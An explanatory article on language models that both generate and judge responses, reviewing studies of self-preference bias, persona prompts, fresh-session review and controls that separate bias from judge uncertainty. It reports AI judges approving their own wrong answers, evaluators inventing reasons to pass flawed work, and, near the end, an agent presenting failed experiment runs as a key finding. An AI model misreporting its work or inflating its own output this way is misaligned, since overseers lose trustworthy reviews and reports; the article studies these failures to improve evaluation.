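# Using one model to both generate and judge responses, and what persona prompts change

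## How one model comes to generate and judge the same text

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to write answers, essays and computer code, and also to score a model's writing, choose between two versions of it, or list its faults. Often the same model writes the text and judges it. A developer sends the model a question, then sends its answer back with new instructions, such as "you are a highly critical reviewer". Whether the resulting verdict deserves trust depends on what the new instructions change.

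The *generator* is the model, or the single call to a model, that produces a response. The *judge* returns a verdict on the response, and a *critic* returns written objections meant to improve it.

In an early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared the verdicts of three chat models with human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues did not conclude whether the effect was real, because they had little data, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some other models. They called it "self-enhancement bias", but it is now usually called *self-preference*.

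### Two calls, one set of weights

Training produces a set of numbers, the model's *weights*, which hold what it has learned about subjects such as chemistry or Python. Ordinary use does not change them. The text the model receives is the *prompt*, and the part containing the developer's standing instructions is the *system prompt*. A *session* is one conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide to the Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation with every request.

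Suppose a developer asks a model for a proof, then tells the same model to grade the proof as a strict examiner. Only the input text differs between the two calls. If the model's weights encode a false version of a theorem, both calls draw on that version, and the words "strict examiner" do not correct it.

A second call to the model can still catch a mistake from the first, because checking a line is a different task from writing it. But the text in the prompt can also lead the model to judge wrongly. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 solved when they asked it directly, but misjudged when the prompt contained other models' wrong answers.

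### Forms of verdict

A judge can compare two answers and pick the better one, or give a single answer a score. Comparing every pair requires many judgments, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Scoring requires fewer, but scores can miss small differences and may shift with a different judge model. When comparing answers, judges also tend to prefer whichever comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

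When answers are either right or wrong, the judge can accept or reject each one, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether the prompt includes an answer key. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut that to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. A judge with a key mostly has to compare the response with the key rather than solve the problem itself, so good results with a key are weak evidence that it can judge well without one.

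A critic's output is prose. It may come with a score, but its use lies in telling the generator what to fix.

### Where one model does both jobs

Benchmarks are the most visible case. A benchmark with open-ended questions needs a grader, and the strongest grader is often one of the models being tested. In the medical evaluation that *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes, eight models each ranked a set of answers that included their own, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did. Arena-Hard, an older ranking introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the default judge of a group of models that included OpenAI's.

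Loops of drafting, criticising and revising put both jobs inside a single task. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the basic recipe. Write M for the model, x for the task, p for an instruction, and ‖ for joining pieces of text end to end. The loop then runs as follows:

- draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
- feedback: fb₀ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y₀)
- revision: y₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀)

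The feedback and revision steps repeat up to four times in their experiments, and the same model, M, performs every step. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs beat single drafts by about 20 percentage points on average. For some of those tasks GPT-4 replaced human raters, so part of the gain depends on the judgments of a model that was also being tested. On maths, where answers are objectively right or wrong, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback step. ChatGPT's feedback on maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and gains exceeded 5% when an outside source could flag wrong answers.

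The design is still in use. In *CriticGen* (2026), one model scores an answer, diagnoses its weaknesses, suggests a change and rewrites the answer, using one list of criteria throughout.

Coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, now review it too. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* documents a review command that starts a dedicated reviewer. This reviewer uses the current session's model by default, and OpenAI's sample configuration file leaves the override unset. Unless the programmer changes that setting, the model that wrote the code in that session also reviews it.

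In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found AI agents such as Copilot and Codex both writing and reviewing code changes proposed on GitHub. They use the term "closed-loop AI review" when AI both writes and reviews a change, even if the two agents come from different companies. Their data do not show whether people also reviewed these changes.

Finally, a model can grade its own outputs during training, and the grades then change its weights. Yuan, Pang and colleagues did this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). In *AudioRSI* (2026), a copy of the model compares the model's lines of reasoning with one another, and the training adds the result to a reward for correct final answers.

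### Three meanings of "role"

People say that a model "plays a different role" when it reviews, and the word covers three separate things.

The same model can have different jobs in the pipeline, generator or judge, and different personas. A *persona prompt* is an instruction that tells the model who to be. Personas are common in judging; the sample templates in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, open with "You are an expert evaluator". *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings on whether personas help as mixed, with some reports of better reasoning and one of no reliable gain on factual questions.

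The remaining sense is technical. Chat systems tag each piece of text with a *message role*. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists the usual four: system for instructions, user for outside input, assistant for the model's earlier output, and tool for the results of tool calls. The tag doesn't prove who wrote the text. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) stated that the application, not the model, sets the role. In its guide, Anthropic likewise tells developers that they may write assistant messages themselves. A program can therefore give a model its earlier output labeled as a user message, or someone else's text labeled as the model's own output.

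In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review programs in all four pairings. The writer's prompt always began "You are an expert competitive programmer" and the reviewer's always began "You are an expert code reviewer". This design can isolate the effect of changing the weights but not the effect of changing the persona, because the persona changed whenever the job did.

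### Four degrees of separation

*Role separation* is the degree to which the judging call is independent of the generating call. Four arrangements cover most of what people build.

With *new instructions only*, the model is told to judge what it has just written in the same conversation. Anthropic did this in a system for building whole applications, described in a March 2026 engineering post. The generator had to assess its own work at the end of each stage before handing it on. Anthropic reports that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human observer finds it mediocre.

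In *fresh-session review*, a judge with the same weights evaluates the response in a new session, without seeing how it was produced. Anthropic recommends this in the guide to its coding agent, Claude Code. The reviewer sees only the changes and the criteria, not the reasoning behind the changes, and Anthropic states that a fresh context keeps Claude from being biased toward code it just wrote. The engineering post gives a more qualified account. Its separate evaluator was still generous to model-written work, and in early runs it found real problems but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. Several rounds of prompt changes made the evaluator acceptable to the engineer, whose own judgement was the standard. This is one person's experience with a few builds, but it suggests that a new session and a skeptical prompt are different remedies.

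*Different training* changes the model's weights. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses separate parameters for the actor, which answers, and the critique model, which comments, so that training can improve one without altering the other. A copy of the model, like the critic in *AudioRSI*, does not count as different training because it starts with the same knowledge and gaps.

When a different model judges the responses, usually one from another developer, the arrangement is called *cross-model review*. *Evaluate model performance using another LLM as a judge*, the manual for AWS's evaluation service, requires two different models for this kind of job. Two versions of Claude would satisfy the rule as written, though they belong to one *model family* and may have much in common.

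These arrangements cannot be strictly ranked by how separate the judge is from the generator. A different model that receives the entire conversation has separate weights, but its input includes every justification the generator gave. Self-Refine uses one model, but its feedback call receives only the task and the draft, which makes it close to a fresh session.

### Strict judges and good judges

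To test any of these arrangements, an experimenter needs a *reference verdict*: a verdict taken as true, from an answer key, human raters or a panel of unrelated models. Two rates then describe an accept/reject judge. *Recall* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The *false-rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Take 100 invented answers, 50 wrong and 50 correct:

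| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Recall | False-rejection rate | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 70% | 10% | 80 |
| Strict | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 90% | 30% | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 100% | 50 |

The strict judge catches ten more errors than the lenient one but also rejects ten more good answers. It has higher *strictness*, the tendency to reject answers regardless of quality, but no better *discrimination*, the ability to tell good answers from bad, since recall exceeds the false-rejection rate by 60 points in both rows. Anyone who looks only at recall will mistake the strict judge for an improvement and the last judge for a perfect one.

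In practice, a critical persona can lead a model to report problems that aren't there. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

Accuracy alone can also mislead. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models an answer key and had them accept or reject 600 answers to very hard questions. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of a judge's errors that were wrongful approvals differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models, and more detailed prompts lowered it by 28.9 points. At that accuracy a judge makes only about 21 errors, so even the larger difference may reflect only a dozen answers. The correct labels also came largely from the judges' own near-unanimous votes, which would hide any error they all shared.

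### The argument against self-judging

The case for keeping the two jobs apart runs roughly like this:

1. A judge should not favour the author of the response.
2. A judge should not share the author's errors.
3. A model that judges its own responses does both.
4. A persona prompt cannot cure either.

Self-preference and shared errors are different faults in a judge. A judge that shares the author's errors will approve a false claim whoever wrote it, because the claim agrees with what its weights encode. Self-preference makes a judge favour its own text, perhaps even when it has the knowledge to tell that the text is worse. Fixing one fault may do nothing for the other. For instance, removing every trace of authorship does not fill a gap in the judge's knowledge.

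The first two premises set a standard, and the other two are factual claims that experiments can test. The fourth is only about instructions that tell a model who to be, so a fresh session, further training or an answer key might still help. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) reports advice against using one model to both generate and judge responses, but it also describes a method that supplies a reference answer to reduce the bias even when a model grades itself.

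*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues more broadly that a model's judgement of model output is the same kind of thing as what it is meant to justify, so the justification is circular, and that no better model or calibration can fix this. If the argument is sound, it applies to every model judge, including one from another developer, so it gives no particular reason to avoid self-judging. It also does not address reliability. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. That is evidence of how reliable a judge is, even if its verdicts cannot serve as proof.

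The four premises support the usual recommendation, to use a separate model as judge, only if that judge is less biased towards the model that wrote the response and shares fewer of its errors. This further premise is also empirical, and it may be false for models from the same family. In Arena-Hard's own check, GPT-4-Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's lower.

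## Self-preference and how to tell it from a correct judgement

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should pick its own more often when it judges, so a high rate of picking its own does not establish self-preference.

Suppose a judge compares its answers to 100 questions with another model's answers and picks its own 70 times. That 70% win rate is too high if an answer key favours the judge's answers in 50 cases and too low if the key favours them in 85, so the win rate alone can't show whether the judge is biased. Scores have the same problem. Self-preference is usually measured as the gap between the scores a judge gives its own responses and the scores it gives other models' responses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Surface* that this gap also widens when the judge's responses really are better. Any measurement of self-preference therefore needs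 a reference verdict, and the choice of reference matters a good deal.

### Earned and unearned votes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's votes for itself into those it earned and those it did not. The split uses three numbers:

- *Accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. Despite the name, it measures the model as a writer.
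- The *legitimate rate* is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better.
- The *harmful rate* is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse.

A judge's votes for itself come from both groups of comparisons:

share of votes for itself = accuracy × legitimate rate + (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate

Roytburg and colleagues define bias as this share minus the accuracy, that is, the votes the judge gave itself minus the votes it deserved. Rearranging gives

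bias = (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate)

The first term is credit the judge did not earn, and the second is merit it failed to recognise.

For example, a judge whose own answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons might pick it in 54 of those 60 (90%) and in 16 of the other 40 (40%). It would then pick its own answer 70 times, when that answer was better only 60 times, so its bias would be 0.10. The formula gives the same result: 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

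The two terms can cancel. Suppose the same judge recognises its better answers in 44 of 60 cases instead of 54. It now votes for itself 60 times, so its overall bias is zero, yet it gets 32 of the 100 comparisons wrong, including 16 where it wrongly chooses its own answer. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues focus on the harmful rate rather than the overall bias.

### Strong models and their own mistakes

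An answer key gives the cleanest reference verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, not the *Beyond the Surface* team) used three sets of questions with checkable answers: MATH500 (maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions of fact) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks, checked by running the code). The judges were 11 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families. They ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion weights, written as 3B and 72B in their names.

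Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a 1B Llama to GPT-4o. The prompt did not name the models that wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. To test whether a judge had chosen correctly, they kept only the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly.

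Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on code. They also voted for themselves more often, and most of those votes were right. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer over an opponent's on MATH500, and only one of the two was correct, it was right 96.6% of the time. The largest Llama was right 95.2% of the time. On the other two sets, both models were right between 81% and 89% of the time.

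The same models judged poorly when their own answers were wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. In such cases, more capable judges tended to choose their own answer more often. This trend was clear on maths and MMLU but weaker on code.

These results fit together because strong models make few mistakes. For example, a model's own answer might be right in 96 of 100 such comparisons. As the judge, it picks itself in all 96, and also in 3 of the 4 where its answer is wrong. Of its 99 votes for itself, 97% are correct, but its harmful rate is 75%. Someone ranking two models by their win rates would hardly notice the three bad votes. Someone who wants the judge to catch the generator's mistakes cares mostly about the four comparisons where the generator was wrong, and the judge fails in three of them.

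Chen and colleagues compared the 86% with the model's overall rate of voting for itself on MATH500, which was 55%. The difference is less informative than it looks because the overall rate includes questions that both models answered correctly, where a tie is a sensible verdict.

A judge can also have a high harmful rate without favoring its own answers. The questions that a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard ones, and a judge that cannot solve a question may have no good way to tell which of two answers is right. A judge that picks at random has no preference for its own answers, but its harmful rate is 50%. If its own answers are better in only 30 of 100 comparisons, it still picks them 50 times on average, so the formula gives it a bias of 0.20.

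### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. It compares the judge with itself on the same question and changes only whose wrong answer the judge sees:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer lost to a third model's answer, according to the reference verdict.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
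3. Find another model whose answer to that question also lost to the third model's answer.
4. Put this substitute where the judge's own answer was, and record the probability that the judge votes for it.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

If several models failed the question, the procedure averages over all of their answers. A paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, then checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

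In the worked example, the judge picked its own worse answer 40% of the time. If it picks other models' equally bad answers 33% of the time, then 33 of the 40 percentage points are poor judgement regardless of who wrote the answer, and only 7 can be due to the answer being its own. The coin-tossing judge picks the worse answer 50% of the time in both cases, so its difference is zero.

They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier experiments, covering 9 datasets and 16 models. One was the study with answer keys by Chen and colleagues. Another was *Beyond the Surface*, which covers open-ended instructions, translation and truthfulness and uses the majority vote of three unrelated models as its reference. The other two were the reading-comprehension test from Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* and the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and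 colleagues. The table gives some of the results. QuALITY is the reading-comprehension set, AlpacaEval is the set of open-ended instructions, and XSum is one of the two sets of news summaries.

| Judge | Dataset | Harmful rate | Difference from substitutes, in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QuALITY | 30.0% | −6.5 | 2,259 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 | 129 |
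| GPT-4 | XSum | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |

On QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B picked its own wrong answers 30% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 36.5% of the time, so if anything it favored its own less. A study without this comparison would report the 30% as self-preference. On AlpacaEval, the same comparison removes nearly half of Gemma-2-9B's harmful self-preference rate, but the remaining 22.9 points are far too many to be due to chance.

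Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 show a positive difference that is statistically significant, five show a positive difference that could be noise, and 21 show a difference of zero or less. The control also changes which models look worst. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest harmful rates before the control and the largest difference after it.

Roytburg and colleagues conclude in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that uncertainty in the judge accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure appears in three versions. The abstract applies it to the findings that stay significant, which would mean almost the opposite. The lay summary gives it as the share of reported instances that lack the signature of real self-preference. Only the version in the body of the paper agrees with the table of results, where the relative drops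 average 89.6% across 50 combinations, excluding the four that involve news summaries. The average harmful rate of about 39 points shrinks to a difference of about 5 points.

Some of those drops exceed 100%, because the judge picked the substitutes more often than its own answers, and they pull the average up. Capping those drops at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. With or without the cap, most of the measured effect disappears on average across these judges.

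### How far to trust the control

The control relies on the substitute being as bad as the answer it replaces, but the reference verdict shows only that both are worse than the third model's answer. One could be nearly right and the other nonsense. Roytburg and colleagues checked this indirectly. The substitutes for judges with high win rates came from models with similarly high win rates (a correlation of 0.85), and restricting the substitutes to models of similar overall accuracy led to the same conclusions.

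A positive difference also has more than one possible cause. Suppose the right option on a multiple-choice question is C, but the judge's weights encode B. The judge will pick its own answer, B, over C. It may well reject another model's answer of D, since nothing it learned supports D. The difference is then positive, even though the judge would have accepted B from any model. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. The judge's mistaken beliefs therefore probably do not account for all of the difference, though the check is limited by its smaller number of questions.

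The control could also lead to an underestimate of self-preference. If some substitutes come from the judge's own model family, and the judge favours that family, the subtraction removes part of the bias it is meant to measure.

The reference verdicts are less reliable for open-ended tasks, where they came from other language models. For instance, GPT-5 judged the news summaries after a small check against human ratings. These models were not among the judges under test, so they had no text of their own to favour, but they may have other biases.

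Another result supports the uncertainty explanation. Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly each judge's vote was split on questions it had got wrong. A split near 50–50 means the judge could hardly choose. Judges that were unsure about their own wrong answers were about equally unsure about the substitutes, again with a correlation of 0.85, so seeing their own text did not make them noticeably more decided.

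### What remains grows with size

An average over 50 combinations gives a 3B model as much weight as a 72B one, although the two behave differently. On MMLU, the difference that remains after the control rises with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3B to 10.3 at 7B, 12.9 at 14B, 17.1 at 32B and 19.3 at 72B. On the same questions, the Llama models go from −12.6 points at 3B to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. On AlpacaEval, the three smallest Qwen models show no difference, and the 32B model shows one of 11.9 points.

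The trend is less regular on code, where Qwen2.5-32B shows almost no difference, and the large models make so few errors that their figures rest on small samples. Qwen2.5-72B's drop from 54.1% to 20.0 points on MATH500 comes from 20 questions. Still, the pattern agrees with what Chen and colleagues found before anyone had applied the control, and it means the 10.4% figure is a poor guide to large models. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, nearly a third of the harmful rate remains after the control.

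Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They gave 20 models pairs of equally good responses, so there was no quality difference to correct for and an unbiased judge should pick its own response about half the time. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased.

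Letting the judge reason before it votes might help. Chen and colleagues reported that longer reasoning lowered the harmful rate. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with their control and found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in the Qwen models and on MMLU generally. They asked ordinary chat models to think step by step, whereas Chen and colleagues also tested models trained specifically for long reasoning. The benefit may therefore be real for those models, but it has not yet been tested with the same control.

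### Scores and lenient judges

A judge that gives scores may rate its own text higher than people do only because it rates all text higher. If we compare its scores for its own text with human scores, we would then mistake this leniency for self-preference.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a number. Leaving out the family term and a small correction for each scoring criterion, their model is

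judge's score = constant + leniency + β × human score + γ × (1 if the judge wrote the text, otherwise 0) + error

Leniency is a fixed amount that each judge adds to every text's score, regardless of who wrote it. β measures how closely the judge's scores follow human scores. γ is self-preference, the extra points a judge gives its own text compared with another model's text of the same quality. In the paper's example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people score both texts at 0.5, the judge gives the other model's text 0.4 and its own 0.65.

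In a simulation without the human scores, a judge whose own texts were worse than its rivals' appeared fair, because its self-preference offset the difference in quality. When its texts were better, the whole difference in scores looked like bias.

Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries. Three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 responses on six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness, and then the nine models rated them too. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses extra points. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave their own almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, had found no sign of self-preference in GPT-3.5.

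The method depends on accurate human scores. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Agreement was only 0.28 on a measure that corrects for this, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The authors argue that such measures are too severe when most ratings are alike. A more expert team agreed with the annotators on 91% of a sample.

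If the reference annotations miss part of what makes a strong model's responses better, the regression attributes that part to authorship, and the model looks biased toward its own responses. For the same reason, a weak model seems to underrate its own responses. This error would roughly produce the positive results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the negative result for Llama 3 8B. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, does not fit this pattern, so the error is unlikely to be the full explanation.

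The estimates also pool all six criteria, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a judge's self-preference can differ between criteria, citing Llama 3 8B as an example. A single figure for a judge may therefore not describe its self-preference on any one criterion well.

### Judges that mark themselves down

At least one model besides Llama 3 8B also seems to under-rate itself. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had several models judge one another's answers in pairs and turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. After each comparison, the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was a surprise. Each judge's verdicts produce a separate ranking of all the models, including the judge itself. Zhang and colleagues compared the rating each model gave itself with the average rating it received from the other judges.

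On the Arena-Hard questions, the differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for GLM-4-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. On 100 prompts the team wrote, they ranged from −21% to +56%. The signs of these differences are more meaningful than their sizes, because Elo predictions depend only on the gap between two ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged but make the percentages smaller.

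GPT-4o over-rates its own answers in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study and under-rates them in Zhang and colleagues'. The tasks and the form of the verdict differ, but the reference may matter most. The first study compares GPT-4o's judgements with people's, and the second compares them with other models'. If other models rate GPT-4o's answers more highly than people do, GPT-4o can rate them too high by the human standard and too low by the other models' standard. The medical evaluation in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* also took other judges as its reference, so the same doubt applies to its finding that all eight models favoured themselves.

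Zhang and colleagues use the disagreement among judges to correct self-preference. A small neural network takes as input the two answers and how closely each resembles the judge's own answer to the same question, then sets how far the verdict moves the ratings. Training pulls every judge towards the average of all the judges and uses no human labels. On the team's own prompts, the gap between a model's rating of itself and its rating from others narrowed to between −15% and +4%, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

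The better agreement with people is evidence that the correction helps, but the narrower gap is weak evidence by itself because the training aims to produce it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good judge may lose some accuracy when it is trained to be more like the rest, and that a bias most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, will remain in the average.

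### Evidence on newer models

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and there is less evidence on newer models. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising text, including their own, where a program could check whether the result followed the instructions. They found little or no self-preference. This result may not carry over to open-ended judging, such as deciding which of two essays is better, because revising text to meet explicit requirements is a narrower task and depends less on taste.

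*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports less favourable results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. None met that standard, and in research tasks the models preferred their own output to better human work.

If Epoch's staff were right about which work was better, this is the harmful case, in models far stronger than Qwen2.5-72B. It does not show that authorship was the reason, because the models may have been unable to recognise good research, whoever did it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an incident from Epoch's previous round that makes this explanation plausible. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It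 then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. There was no rival piece of work, so a preference between authors cannot explain the mistake.

The swap would also separate the two explanations for Epoch's tasks. Researchers could show GPT-6.2 Astra the human work beside an attempt by Fable 5.2 that is as flawed as Astra's own, and see whether it still picks the flawed attempt.

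## What makes a model favour its own text

When Roytburg and colleagues swapped the judge's wrong answer for another model's, most of the apparent self-preference disappeared, but some remained, especially in large models. Researchers have proposed three main causes. The judge may recognise its own text and favour it for that reason (*recognition*). It may over-rate any text it can easily predict, and its own text is usually the easiest (*familiarity*). Or training may have given the model certain writing habits, such as opening with a caveat, and also taught it to rate those habits highly (*style*).

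These causes imply different scores for text the judge did not write. If the cause is recognition, another model's text gets no bonus unless the judge mistakes it for its own. If the cause is familiarity, another model's text gets the same bonus when it is equally predictable to the judge. If the cause is style, two models with the same training should favour each other's text about as much as their own, and rewriting both answers in a new style should shrink the preference. Familiarity and style are harder to separate from each other than from recognition, because a model's habits are part of what makes its text predictable to it.

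### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise news articles from two collections that also contained human summaries. They then showed each model its own summary beside one from another source and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

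GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the other two models. All three models favoured their own summaries.

To test whether recognition drives the preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own text. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models picked out their own more than 90% of the time. Across all the fine-tuned versions, preference rose with recognition in a nearly straight line. This included versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels.

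Panickssery and colleagues say that this does not establish the cause. Some other property of a summary could explain both answers. If one summary reads more naturally to the judge, it may choose that one whether asked which is better or which it wrote. The team also had no reference judgement of the summaries' quality. Roytburg and colleagues later found that, on one of the two collections, GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own inferior ones.

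GPT-4 also behaved differently when it was shown one summary at a time. It rarely said it had written a text, even when it had, yet its ratings still showed signs of self-preference. The probability it gave to "yes, I wrote this" contained some information about the real author, so weak recognition might still play a part. But it seems a model can favour its own text without saying that it wrote it.

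### Familiarity

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given everything before it. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A reply with the same meaning whose tokens each had a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Since a model mostly writes tokens to which it gives high probability, its own text tends to have low perplexity under that model.

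Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. They first measured how often each of eight judges agreed with the voters. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when voters preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight judges.

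Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the voters' in each group. Four of the six judges they could test favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. To test whether authorship also mattered, they separated the pairs that included the judge's own reply from those that did not. At a given difference in perplexity, each of the same four judges chose its own reply about as often as it chose another model's. We would expect this if judges favour familiar text, but not if they favour replies they recognise as their own.

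This second part leaves out GPT-4, the most biased judge in the study, because the team could not obtain its perplexities. The explanation is therefore untested for that model. The result for one of the four judges, the Pythia model from the OpenAssistant project, is also puzzling. It over-rated low-perplexity text, and its own replies had low perplexity for it, yet it slightly under-rated them.

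Many newer models don't favour their own answers, as they should if familiarity alone explained the preference. Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers and measured how often each chose its own. As a baseline, they measured how often it chose a designated answer when neither was its own. The difference between the two rates is the effect of including the judge's own answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against 42.2%. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine chose them less often than the baseline, and three showed almost no effect. Some of the nine were poor judges in general, but five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the better answer at least 83% of the time when the difference in quality was large.

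Perplexity also leaves much of a judge's behaviour unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a 14B judge's preferences with the difference in perplexity between two answers, which were sometimes in different languages. The correlations were about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for at most 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

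### A taste that models share

If recognition matters, each judge should favour its own text more than other judges favour that text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this with data from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models each described products, research papers and films. The same five then chose between a model's description and a human one, so the results form a grid of writers and judges.

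Żatuchin's analysis removes from the grid how much every judge likes a given writer's text and how much a given judge likes model-written text in general. Any preference a model still shows for its own text is the bonus for authorship, which came to 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The preference the models shared was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time.

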